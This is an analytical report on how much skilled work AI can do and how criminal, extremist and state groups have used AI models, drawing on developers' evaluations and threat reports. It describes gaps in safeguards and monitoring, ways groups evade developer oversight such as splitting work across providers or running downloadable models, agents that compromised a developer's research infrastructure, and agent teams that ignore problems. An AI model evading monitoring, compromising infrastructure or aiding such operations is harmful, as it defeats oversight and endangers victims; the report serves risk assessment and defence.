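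The contractor case in The Next Web shows how such an exemption can fail. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biological classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors gave feedback on its models. Outside vendors had vetted the about 50,000 people with access, but often too weakly to stop even the amateurs CB-1 describes. The setting that turned off the blocking also turned off the usual logging, so routine reviews could not find misuse. When Anthropic later searched the raw transcripts, it found no clearly concerning cases.

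Refusing requests is even less useful for the ordinary roles in a harmful organisation. A fraud ring needs messages translated, accounts kept and schedules drawn up, but so does a travel agency. A model that refused to translate friendly messages into Portuguese would be useless to millions of people and would barely hinder the ring. The evidence of harm is in patterns of use, such as forty accounts that share a payment card and send the same invented life story to hundreds of strangers, rather than in any single message.

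Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report* (2026) describes misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, including scams, surveillance and influence operations. Anthropic used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards and shared intelligence with the authorities and other companies where appropriate.

Looking for patterns creates many false alarms, because harmful organisations are rare among customers. Suppose 100 of a million business accounts belong to criminal groups, and a monitoring system detects 90% of them but also flags 1% of the innocent accounts. It would flag 90 criminal accounts and 9,999 innocent ones, so fewer than one flag in a hundred would be correct. These flags can help investigators decide where to look, but automatically banning every flagged account would mostly punish ordinary businesses. Monitoring also requires the developer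 to keep and examine records of legitimate users' work. A careful group can divide its work among several providers, or run a downloadable model on its own computers, where no developer can see the pattern.

The type of attacker also affects how well a developer must protect its model from theft. For CB-1, Anthropic's main concern has been that many people might get round the safeguards, and its industry recommendations include only precautions against opportunistic theft. A well-resourced team could try to steal the model and remove its safeguards, so for CB-2 Anthropic recommends security roughly at the fourth of RAND's five levels, which is meant to withstand most operations by leading state-sponsored groups. At the AI research threshold, it also recommends internal controls to prevent the developer's own staff, even the chief executive, from using the models to cause a catastrophe.

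## How much of a skilled job can AI do today?

AI now does large parts of several skilled jobs, and it makes some people in those jobs several times faster. There is much less evidence that it can do a whole skilled job without human direction. The most detailed tests cover the work of scientific experts and AI researchers, because AI developers set safety thresholds for both.

### Scarce scientific experts

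The newest evidence on whether AI can replace a rare scientist comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026. In one exercise, teams had 16 hours to work on a hard scientific problem with the model's help, and graders scored their reports. One scenario concerned bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria), and another concerned rare-earth metals.

*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the main results. The graders estimated that reproducing the reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5. Sixteen hours is two working days, so the estimate implies that the model made the teams about seven times as fast. Most participants (13 of 16 in one scenario and 14 of 16 in the other) said they could not have finished in time without it. However, nobody tried to reproduce the work without AI,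 so both results are guesses.

The reports were also not very good. None has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the best one overall came from a team of bacteriophage experts. Anthropic found the model very good at reviewing literature and analysing data, but described "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment". The model cited papers that had little bearing on the problem and overstated the originality of minor variations on existing work. A team could therefore use it in place of a good research assistant, but would still need someone to decide which ideas were worth pursuing.

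Anthropic judged that its models fall short of CB-2, its threshold for replacing world-leading weapons specialists, because of this difference. For the previous model, Mythos 5.1, it listed weak new ideas, poor strategic judgement, poor technical calibration and a tendency to make mistakes that only someone with considerable expertise can catch. The last matters most for role substitution, because a team that needs a specialist to check the AI's work still has to recruit one.

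One exercise with Mythos 5.1 came unusually close to a direct test of role substitution. Five teams, each with a PhD-level biologist and an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. The biologist was a plant disease specialist on two teams and a general microbiologist on the other three. The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell which reports came from specialist teams, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Anthropic concluded that the generalists had largely overcome their lack of expertise. The specialists' small advantage came from noticing technical problems that the model had missed.

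This suggests that a team with a good model may not need to recruit a plant pathologist to write such a plan. But there were only five teams, and because all of them had the model, the exercise cannot show how far apart generalists and specialists would have been without it. The specialists were also not world-leading experts, and nobody had to make the plans work.

Anthropic also asked experts to rate the model's help with dangerous scenarios from 0 (no more useful than a textbook or simple web search) to 4 (comparable to a world-leading expert). The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning that the model saves an expert meaningful time. Two of the three chemists considered it comparable to a knowledgeable expert, but the third gave it 0. The chemists' ratings span too much of the scale to support much of a conclusion, but no expert has yet given any of Anthropic's models a 4.

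The experts' comments are more informative than their scores. Mythos 5.1 tended to produce optimistic plans and dismiss practical obstacles, but it readily revised its plans when challenged. Some of its figures turned out to be guesses. People who knew how to question the model caught more of its errors, while others carried them into later work. AI is therefore a better substitute for an additional expert on a team that already has one than for the team's only expert.

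Outside reviewers accepted the decision on Mythos 5.1 but, among other criticisms, thought the model's computing budget was too small in one automated test. The test compared the model with 57 skilled people on a biological design problem. Each person had two to three hours, which the reviewers valued at $150 to $250 an hour. The model could use tools for up to two hours and had a text allowance worth about $50. Models often do better on hard problems with a larger budget. The reviewers also commented on the lack of outside checks, noting that Anthropic had let third parties test a near-final version for other risks, such as autonomy.

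Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 does not meet CB-2, but asks what result would. The estimated time saved has nearly doubled since Opus 5.5, and Anthropic has not said how many days saved, or what feasibility score, would amount to replacing a specialist. Mowshowitz also doubts that this method would give advance warning if someone found a way around the model's weaknesses.

### AI researchers

AI research is the skilled job with the most detailed records of AI use, because the employer also makes the AI and can study how staff use it. Such records can support claims about systems like OpenAI's "automated research intern". *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) defines the intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under the direction of people, who still choose the tasks. Some of these tasks would take a skilled researcher a few days.

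*OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (The Rundown AI, 2026) reports how often OpenAI's agents complete tasks from researchers without anyone stepping in. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March to an estimated 46% in November. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. The mix of tasks also changed, so part of this improvement may come from researchers learning which tasks to delegate.

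AI agents can save a lot of time even if they complete fewer than half of their tasks. Suppose a researcher delegates 100 three-hour tasks to agents and spends 20 minutes checking each result. If the agents complete 46 tasks, they save 138 hours, and checking takes about 33 hours. The researcher gains about 105 hours out of 300, even if the failed attempts are useless. If checking took an hour and a half per task, the researcher would lose time overall.

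Success also varies greatly within the job. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives estimates of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users. Suppose one engineer delegates four monitoring tasks for every coding task, and another with the same job title does the reverse. At these rates, agents would complete about 68% of the first engineer's delegated tasks and 36% of the second's. A single coverage figure for "AI engineer" would be badly wrong for at least one of them.

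Even these rates probably overstate how much of the whole job AI can do, since they cover only work that researchers chose to delegate. In September, high-level planning made up a minimal share of what OpenAI's agents produced. More than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks they completed successfully over the previous six months needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge success and left out tasks with an uncertain outcome, which could bias the rates in either direction.

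The clearest sign of role substitution at OpenAI is in technical support. Several teams used to hold office hours to help researchers with failed experiments. Attendance fell in 2026 as coding agents became good at this kind of troubleshooting, and one team stopped holding the sessions. Its members moved on to improving other systems, so the agents replaced only part of their role.

Anthropic measures the same change differently, using an index based on about 15,000 research and development tasks from its internal records, according to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated AI's role in it on a six-level scale from no involvement to full autonomy. By August 2026, AI "led" 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that AI does most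 of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Over 90% of the work involved at least close collaboration with AI, but AI did none of it fully autonomously.

The 26% therefore does not mean that Anthropic could do without a quarter of its researchers. If each researcher spends a quarter of the week supervising AI-led work, Anthropic still needs all of them. Using Claude to rate Claude is another weakness, although a consistent bias would affect the measured level more than the rise from February to August.

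### Faster research without replacing researchers

Another way to assess AI's contribution is to measure whether research is going faster. METR tried this at Anthropic between August and October 2026. A small team spent 11 weeks studying internal test results, computing power, staffing data and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

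METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8). Its researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and they tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR had no comparison group of Anthropic researchers working without AI. Most of the tests have clear answers, so progress on messier work may be slower. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Readers can therefore check the benchmark trend but have to take on trust much of the case that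 AI is the cause. The result does at least contradict what METR's team had expected, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

As with Anthropic's doubling trigger, doubling the pace of progress requires much more than doubling researchers' output. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much more, writing as a METR employee who did not work on the assessment. Algorithms must improve perhaps two to three times as fast as before, and researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and computing power matter equally, the rate at which they find improvements is proportional to

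√(labour × computing power)

With the same computing power, finding improvements twice as fast takes four times the labour, and three times as fast takes nine times. Cotra then allows for ideas getting harder to find and arrives at a roughly tenfold gain, close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff informally report.

Both numbers are very uncertain, so the match is less impressive than it looks. The tripling would need only about 5 times the labour if labour counted for two-thirds of research progress instead of half, and 27 times if it counted for a third. As for the staff's figure, METR had already criticised how an earlier Anthropic survey framed its questions, and pointed to its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers about AI's usefulness.

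A survey at OpenAI suggests a smaller gain. The median respondent, out of 101, would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months' access to the best agents. On a team of ten, this would make six people with agents worth about as much as ten without them, a gain of two-thirds per person. Someone who believed in a twelvefold gain should in principle give up nine of the ten. The two surveys covered different companies and asked different questions, and people may value colleagues for more than their output. Still, the gap is a good reason not to use any single survey figure in a staffing calculation.

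Cotra stresses that a tenfold gain in labour is more like giving every researcher ten days of work in each calendar day than giving them nine colleagues, with none of the meetings and handovers that a larger team needs. Anthropic probably could not have achieved the same acceleration by hiring. A count of residual staff would not capture any of this gain.

The official assessments show the same split between speeding up work and replacing workers. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 was "not close to substituting" for its research scientists and engineers, especially the more senior ones. Yet in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considered it plausible that the company's models had crossed the early-warning threshold for acceleration by mid-July, though it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

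### Office and freelance work

For other skilled jobs, the main evidence comes from tests that imitate paid work. OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan et al., 2025) contains tasks from 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses and accountants. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) uses 240 real projects that freelancers had already completed for pay, such as animations, architectural drawings and games. *TheAgentCompany* (Xu et al., 2024) simulates a software company in which an AI agent has to use the firm's internal websites and message simulated colleagues.

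Their results differ greatly, largely because "success" means something different in each. The table adds two newer measures for comparison: OpenAI's internal record of research tasks, and FrontierCode 2.0, a programming test whose results Anthropic included in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

| Measure | What counts as success | Best result and date |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Professionals who don't know which is which rate the AI's work as good as an expert's, or better | 48%, September 2025 |
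| Remote Labor Index | A reasonable client would accept the work as at least as good as the freelancer's | 2.5%, October 2025 |
| TheAgentCompany | The agent completes every part of the task | 24%, December 2024 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | The people who maintain the software would accept the change | 49.1%, November 2026 |
| OpenAI's two-to-four-hour tasks | The agent finishes without human help | 46%, October 2026 |

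The first three rows give the results published when each test came out. Models have improved too much since then for these results to indicate what AI can do now. On GDPval, for example, OpenAI reported about 71% for GPT-5.2 three months later. The contrast between GDPval and the Remote Labor Index is still useful because the two tests came out within weeks of each other. AI matched professionals on almost half of the GDPval tasks but completed almost none of the work in the Remote Labor Index.

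In GDPval, the AI gets everything it needs at the start and produces a single document, spreadsheet or presentation, which takes an expert about seven hours on average. The freelance projects took people about 29 hours on average, and many required several files that had to fit together. A missing or corrupted file could make an otherwise good project worthless to the client. Errors compound here as they do in Kremer's O-ring model, so performance on short tasks is a poor guide to performance on long ones.

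Neither test covers a whole role. A freelancer also has to find clients, ask what they want and revise the work when they change their minds. TheAgentCompany included some of this. Agents could do much of the programming, but they often had trouble with simple exchanges with colleagues and with awkward office software.

The answer also depends on how assessors check the work. In 2025, METR's *Research Update* compared automated tests of AI-written code with a fuller review of documentation, test coverage and code quality. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the automated tests on 38% of tasks, but METR concluded that such scoring overestimates what a model can do. Passing automated tests may still be enough for a fraud ring that needs a fake investment site to work for a month and doesn't need good documentation.

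Usage figures are a much weaker guide to whether AI can fill a role. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, reports that the median OpenAI employee in a legal role generated 13 times as much AI output in June 2026 as in November 2025. This shows that agents have spread well beyond programmers. But the figure doesn't distinguish between agents doing more of a lawyer's work, needing many attempts, and writing long drafts that nobody reads.

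### Teams of AI agents

An organisation that fills many roles with AI also needs the agents to work together. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan et al., 2026) investigated why groups of agents can behave less safely than a single agent on software and consulting tasks. Much of the difference came from diffusion of responsibility, which also affects groups of people. Agents in teams checked less and more often ignored a problem or passed it to another agent.

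Adding a second checker can let more errors through. If an agent catches 90% of the errors in work it checks, one agent that always checks will miss 10%. If two such agents share the job and each checks only half the time, expecting the other to do it, each catches 45% of errors and together they miss about 30%.

Group chats and mutual criticism did not reliably solve diffusion of responsibility in the experiments. Putting one agent in charge of safety helped, as did having a coordinator publish a safety specification for the team. Both remedies take few resources, and neither requires another person. If they also work for ordinary mistakes, diffusion of responsibility may be only a temporary obstacle to staffing an organisation with AI.

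The effect could harm or help a harmful organisation. A fraud ring would suffer if its agents ignored a failed payment or a victim who had contacted the police. But it might benefit if agents that each handle a small part of the fraud are less likely to object to it. This is speculation, because Srinivasan and colleagues studied lawful work, but it is a reason for developers to test how teams of agents, as well as single agents, respond to harmful projects.

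AI can also do part of the supervision. Anthropic's monitoring system covered more than a billion agent decisions in August 2026 and blocked about one in 47,000 of them, according to IT之家. A second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and only about 50 of these go to a human reviewer. This is far less human attention than in the fraud example, which assumed one supervisor for every ten roles. However, these systems check for dangerous actions rather than poor work, and it is unclear from the figures how much they miss. An organisation would also have to build or buy such a system before it could save on supervisors.

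An organisation that relies on one AI system can lose all its agents at once, a risk it does not face with human staff. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It temporarily shut down the service it used for training and paused one type of training on its newest models for two weeks. A criminal group that runs on a commercial model could lose its whole AI workforce if the provider closed its accounts. It could reduce this risk by keeping a downloadable model in reserve, though that model would probably do somewhat lower-quality work.

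### Would a secret organisation get the same results?

Nearly all of this evidence comes from lawful workplaces, and the best of it from the companies that build the models. Their staff have early access to the most capable systems and know how to use them. In October 2026, OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over a year of 250 working days. A state could pay this for its most important scientists, but most criminal groups could not pay it for every member.

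How much of a job AI can do also depends on its safeguards. In its human tests of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic generally gave participants an earlier version without the usual refusals, so the results are closer to what a thief with a copy of the model could get from it than to what a customer of the public version could. Safeguards rarely block ordinary work such as bookkeeping and translation, so the difference there is much smaller.

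Lawful organisations also find it easier to correct their AI. OpenAI's researchers can step in when an agent goes wrong, compare its results with earlier experiments and ask colleagues for advice. A secret laboratory that divides its staff into separate cells may have nobody on hand who can spot a plausible mistake. Mythos 5.1's errors persisted mainly when its users could not challenge them, so a group without experts should expect less from the model than the published exercises suggest.

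Secrecy can also make AI more attractive than it is in these workplaces. A criminal group might reasonably accept an agent that completes half as many tasks as a new member would, because any recruit could become an informer. Research on lawful work can help an analyst estimate what AI can do, but it is little help in judging how poorly AI can perform before a secret organisation would rather recruit a person.

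The date of the evidence can matter as much as the setting. OpenAI's success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and the share of work led by AI at Anthropic rose from almost nothing to a quarter in six months. For a group limited to a model seven months behind OpenAI's, the March figure would be a better starting point. An analyst should therefore record which model each coverage figure refers to and when the group could get an equally good one.

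## Which roles has AI filled in criminal, extremist and state operations?

In known cases, AI has worked as a programmer, translator, analyst, sub-editor and chat operator. People have mostly continued to choose targets, handle money and do anything that requires showing a face or physical work. The cases are good evidence of what AI can do inside a harmful organisation, but very few of them show how many people the organisation needed before and after it adopted AI.

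Much of the detail comes from Anthropic's threat intelligence report on its Claude models, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). An AI developer can learn about part of an organisation's internal workings by reading its members' requests, but it usually cannot see what they do with the results elsewhere.

### Cyberattacks

In August 2025, Anthropic reported that a single criminal had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and threaten to publish it. AI helped break into networks, sorted the stolen files, suggested how much to demand and wrote the ransom notes, while the criminal directed the campaign. A gang would normally divide this work among several people.

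The Day After AI's *Anthropic Report Highlights AI Misuse in Cyber Extortion, Fraud and Ransomware* lists employment fraud by North Korean operatives among its cases. They got remote jobs at foreign companies under false identities and used AI to do work they were not qualified for. AI supplied much of the skill, but the scheme still needed a person for each job because the companies thought they were hiring a human.

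Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation by a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company detected in mid-September 2025. The group targeted about 30 organisations and got into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and made a few decisions in each intrusion, such as whether to go ahead with an attack.

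That percentage is a poor guide to how many staff the group saved. An AI agent can make thousands of small attempts for every decision a person makes, so the remaining 10% to 20% of the work could still require every expert the group had before. The operators also had to check Claude's findings, because it sometimes reported passwords that did not work. Some researchers urge caution about the case because outsiders have done little to validate it, according to AI CERTs, a certification company.

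By 2026, other groups were working in a similar way. Anthropic describes several, including these four:

| Operation | Work that AI did | Work that people kept | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian espionage group | Building and rebuilding tools, running phishing campaigns, sorting stolen data | Deciding on each target, refining the automated workflows | More than 20 organisations targeted |
| Criminals linked to the data-theft collective ShinyHunters | Nearly all the work of one large theft | Setting general goals, making money from the data | Login data for more than 40 corporate systems in about 34 hours |
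| Chinese-speaking espionage group | Looking for software flaws, reconnaissance, collecting documents on a schedule | Development, reviewing results, some of the intrusions | About 50 organisations targeted |
| French-speaking hacktivist | Reconnaissance, writing code, checking findings | Directing the campaign | 42 targets, at least 14 of them breached |

The hacktivist's case is the easiest to interpret, because Anthropic observed one person and could count the targets. This person broke into the target organisations and also built a search service for looking up people connected with a political movement. Anthropic argues that such a campaign would have required many skilled operators a year earlier. That is plausible, but skilled individuals broke into large organisations long before AI, and nobody knows what this person could have done without it.

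Anthropic also concludes that intent now distinguishes states from criminals more than sophistication does. Its findings support a narrower conclusion, that AI made attacks cheaper and let a few people run more of them. None of the operations depended on a technique new to defenders. In several of the most serious ones a person directed every step, and the most automated attacks were not always the most harmful.

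In November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. The agency described the attacks as faster, cheaper and more persistent rather than new, and said good security practice would prevent nearly all of those it had seen. Its account is similar to Anthropic's and is useful support for it, because a national agency learns of attacks from victims, whichever model the attackers used. But a rise in attacks doesn't show whether gangs need fewer members or the same members attack more often.

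Anthropic also studied a larger sample, the 832 accounts it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It found that orchestration, or how well users could direct AI through an operation, had replaced technical skill as the dividing line between low-risk and high-risk users. *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), a summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, reports that 67.3% of the accounts (about 560) used AI to write malicious software. These findings would fit a hacking group in which people who can manage AI agents are scarcer than programmers. However, the sample contains only people whom Anthropic caught, and safeguards that look for malicious code will find many people who write it.

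### Fraud

The best evidence on a criminal workforce still comes from the romance-baiting study by Gressel and colleagues, which found that AI assisted chat operators rather than replacing them. The syndicates had also taken on new staff, running software teams with AI specialists who worked on automating first contact and built tools for translation and faking video. Pilots of fuller automation were still uncommon, described by fewer than 35% of the insiders interviewed about AI.

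The experiment in which volunteers complied more often with an AI agent than with human partners also measured trust. Each volunteer agreed to spend at least 15 minutes a day with each partner for a week, then rated both on standard questionnaires. The AI agent scored higher overall (p = 0.007, so a gap this large would be very unlikely if people trusted both equally). Volunteers also typically sent it 70% to 80% of their messages. After the researchers revealed that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 volunteers identified it correctly. But nearly all of those who had expressed doubts during the week had decided at the time that they were talking to a person.

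The experiment tests the middle of a scam better than its beginning or end. Real targets can stop replying, whereas these volunteers had promised to keep talking. Even so, ten of the 32 people who enrolled dropped out. Installing a free app is also a much smaller step than handing over savings.

A case from April 2026 shows AI doing the chat operator's job at scale. A China-based studio ran more than 20 dating apps and advertised them as fully human. Anthropic found that over two weeks Claude played more than 4,700 invented people in conversations with at least 25,000 users, totalling roughly 2.36 million messages. A worker handling one message a minute for eight hours a day, with no days off, would get through 6,720 messages in two weeks, so Claude did the work of about 350 such workers.

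The studio still recruited about one real person for every three AI personas in the feed that users saw. If that ratio held for the whole network, there were more than 1,500 recruits. They made live video calls and followed users on social media, which helped convince users that the apps were genuine. Another AI model suggested their written replies, so they only had to tap one. AI had taken over most of the conversation, and the recruits were useful mainly because they could prove they were real people.

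The dating apps made users buy coins to keep sending messages, so the studio earned money from each conversation and, unlike a romance-baiting syndicate, did not need a senior specialist to extract someone's savings at the end. Its success with AI therefore doesn't show that a syndicate could automate that last stage. Insiders had named the cost of AI as the main barrier in the scam compounds, and the studio's use of it shows that this cost was no longer prohibitive for every fraud.

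### Propaganda

Extremist groups have used AI mostly for routine media work, such as translating, transcribing and editing. GNET (2025), a research network on extremism and technology, described African terrorist groups' use of AI as emerging and unsophisticated. The Islamic State West Africa Province, for example, used it to edit video and written messages. This saves a media team time and may spare a small group from having to find a translator, but a person still has to decide the group's message.

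Anthropic found similar work in Russian state media. A former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova used Claude to turn Romanian and Moldovan news into Russian articles. A contractor wrote Spanish articles for Latin American readers, and an employee of a state-owned outlet produced captions and voiceover scripts for broadcast. In each case Claude worked as a sub-editor in an operation that already had professional editors. Anthropic judged that Claude allowed one employee to do work that would normally take a trained team. But it could not determine what share of the outlets' output passed through Claude, and it gives no figures for their output before they used it.

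In *Generative Propaganda* (2025), Wack, Ehrett and colleagues compared a Russian-linked website's output before and after it adopted AI. With AI, the site published more articles and covered a wider range of subjects. Readers in a survey experiment found the AI-assisted articles about as persuasive as the earlier ones. This is good evidence that AI raised the volume of propaganda without making it less convincing, but it doesn't establish whether the site used fewer writers.

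AI did the work of a personnel department at a radio station in the Central African Republic. According to Anthropic, a Russian-speaking operator used Claude to write job descriptions and contracts that demanded political loyalty. The operator then scored employees' articles and asked Claude which people to keep and which to dismiss. This gave the operator closer control of the staff, who were still needed.

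Using AI to do writers' jobs does not guarantee readers. A French advertising company used Claude to supply about 70 fake news sites, which published at least 8,913 articles in around 20 languages under the names of invented journalists. Most of the articles that Anthropic identified drew little visible response. Across all the influence operations in its report, established state outlets, including radio and television, reached the widest real audiences. Distribution probably limited the operations more than writing did. The comparison is slightly biased against the fake sites, though, because Anthropic shut down some campaigns before they had time to build an audience.

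### Surveillance offices

Anthropic reports that a Chinese unit that gathers intelligence on religious groups has shrunk from many teams of analysts to a single office, which uses AI to produce thousands of investigations a month. This is the most direct claim that AI reduced an organisation's staff. One operator ran four lines of work at once. Claude translated and summarised the sources, then wrote files on religious leaders to a fixed template.

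If this account is right, AI replaced analysts in the strict sense. But the case study gives no staffing figures for either period or explanation of how Anthropic learned about the earlier teams. The office might also have shrunk for another reason, such as a budget cut, and turned to AI to cope.

In another case, an operator working in line with Chinese state priorities wanted to recruit informants in Syria with access to Uyghur armed units, but did not speak Arabic. Claude drafted messages in the local dialect, translated the replies and played an expert who checked the messages for mistakes. Without AI, the operator would have needed a translator and probably a regional specialist. People still directed the approach and offered the payments, and Anthropic suspects that the operator meant to pass the results to a case officer. This is stronger evidence of role substitution than a rise in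 output would be, because the operator could not have written the messages alone. But Anthropic does not know whether the operator had a translator available and used AI because it was more convenient.

AI has also filled the role of an engineering department. A consultant in Mali, apparently working alone, used Claude to build a surveillance platform for the state intelligence service. According to Anthropic, the platform was designed to monitor about 25 million SIM cards on all three national mobile networks. AI could do most of the programming, but the consultant still needed the state for access to the networks and official registries. The finished platform runs on local AI models, so Anthropic's ban stopped the consultant's work on it but did not shut the platform down.

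### Armed groups

Boko Haram, the jihadist movement in north-east Nigeria, is unusually well documented. Antonia Juelich of the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy conducted 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members and published the results in July 2026. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* reports that both main factions used AI for weapons support, tactical planning, security and post-mission reviews. ASIS's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant* says earlier evidence of terrorists using AI mostly concerned propaganda and recruitment. In Juelich's study, AI's role is closer to that of a technical adviser or staff officer, while people still command, build and fight.

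The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* reports that both factions also set up dedicated AI units and that the Islamic State has trained Boko Haram commanders to use the tools. In *Boko Haram exploited US and Chinese AI chatbots for attacks*, Chow (2026) reports that former members described foreign operatives providing training on specially equipped laptops. Juelich, quoted by ADF Magazine, describes AI use as "institutionalized through specialized units and internal training".

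Boko Haram's AI unit suggests commitment, but it also needs people to question the chatbot, judge its answers, pass them on and train others, so adopting AI may have increased the group's support staff. The group may, however, no longer need to find some experts, such as engineers willing to join an insurgency. Better advice does not show whether it had been looking for them.

The interviews cover life in the group as well as its use of a particular product, which gives them a view that no chatbot company has. In *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, Juelich (2026) writes that she conducted them in summer 2025 and early 2026, and that members told her they had begun using AI years earlier. Vision of Humanity's *Terror groups are using Frontier AI to improve their tactical planning* dates the start of this use to 2023. It also reports that one former ISWAP member credited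 AI-assisted analysis with improving how the group organised its fighters for battle.

That testimony is hard to turn into a measure of uplift. Boko Haram was fighting throughout this period and could have learned the same lesson from its defeats. It was also receiving foreign instructors, who may have taught members other skills besides how to use a chatbot. Researchers can use repeated interviews to check whether a witness's account is consistent, but the witness may still be wrong about why a battle went better.

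Other assessments find smaller effects. Researchers who doubt that AI has transformed terrorism accept that it speeds up propaganda and research but see little evidence of new kinds of attack. Armed groups have usually preferred cheap, dependable tools to advanced ones, and they could study targets online before chatbots existed. Juelich's conclusions are also more limited than some headlines suggest. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), her report emphasises that AI may currently help terrorist groups only with planning attacks and solving problems, and she acknowledges the limitations of her research.

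Much of this disagreement is about which changes matter. A group that plans familiar attacks faster and makes fewer mistakes has not acquired a new capability, so an assessor looking for new weapons would find little to report. An assessor who counts roles would give more weight to steady help with planning and maintenance, because a large insurgency does both every day. The interviews don't show how many additional attacks AI made possible.

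AI has also appeared in plots by people outside armed groups. *"Tell me how to make a bomb": Terrorist use of conversational AI*, an analysis by the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), identifies at least eleven terrorist and extremist plots in Europe and North America since the start of 2025 that involved generative AI. A lone plotter has no staff to replace, but AI might stand in for an accomplice with technical knowledge. It might also do little more than a search engine would have done, and only the details of each plot can show which.

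### Scientific and engineering staff

A group developing rockets and missiles in northern Yemen used Claude in place of human software engineers. Anthropic found its members running several copies at once, with one writing code, another doing research and a third reviewing the first one's work. The group already had the hardware and some expertise, but even with Claude filling the programmers' roles, it had not yet produced a working weapon. It test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and returned to Claude within hours to find out why.

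AI also did more routine work for weapons programmes. At a Moscow design bureau, a procurement manager used it to collect prices, merge spreadsheets and prepare tender documents for around 40 items at a time. Anthropic compares this to the work of a procurement clerk. A weapons programme cannot progress without buying parts, but a test of hard engineering problems would not measure this kind of help.

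The five biological cases in Anthropic's report involve working scientists rather than amateurs. Their research could serve medicine but might also help someone to cause harm. Anthropic does not claim that any of the scientists intended harm, and it withholds their names, institutions and countries. The scientists used Claude to plan studies, analyse data, build computational tools and write up their work, while people still did the laboratory work.

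The amount of help varied widely. One researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, but Anthropic's safeguards had confined the researcher to weaker models, and the company judged the uplift to be limited and mostly clerical. In another case, a more capable model went beyond clerical work and drafted a complete grant application in about an hour, including the central hypothesis and the design of the experiments. But a well-written application may describe a project that fails, and the scientist might have written an equally good one in a few weeks.

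None of the five accounts describes a laboratory dismissing a scientist or deciding not to recruit one. They are consistent with AI assisting existing staff, which can still matter a great deal if it lets a skilled team finish more projects. Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity associated with adversarial state institutions and found about 35 separate research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Anthropic does not take the cases as evidence that an AI-assisted biological threat is imminent.

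### How far can incident reports be trusted?

The published cases are not a fair sample of misuse. Anthropic describes its 2026 cases as the most notable and novel it found, and says they are not typical. Detection may add to the bias, because an operation that sends AI thousands of automated requests is probably easier to notice than a criminal who asks for help with an email. Suppose 1,000 criminal groups use AI, 900 as an assistant and 100 to run most of their work. If a company detects 5% of the first kind and 40% of the second, it will find 45 of the first and 40 of the second. Almost half of the detected groups would then use AI to run most of their work, compared with a tenth of all the groups.

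An AI developer can miss automation that runs on rival or downloadable models, or that looks innocent in isolation. Gressel and colleagues tested three commercial content filters on 250 simulated romance-baiting conversations. The filters correctly detected none of them and flagged only harmless remarks. A syndicate that automated its friendly messages could therefore go unnoticed for a long time.

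Companies choose which cases to publish, and their motives are mixed. A detailed report helps other defenders recognise an attack, but it also advertises the company's monitoring. Describing how one person used Claude to do the work of a team advertises Claude as well. The reports are still worth taking seriously. Anthropic's includes several failures of its own safeguards. It also estimates that Claude's help in one biological case was modest, which a company would not invent to make its model look powerful. But outsiders cannot examine the conversations behind these judgements.

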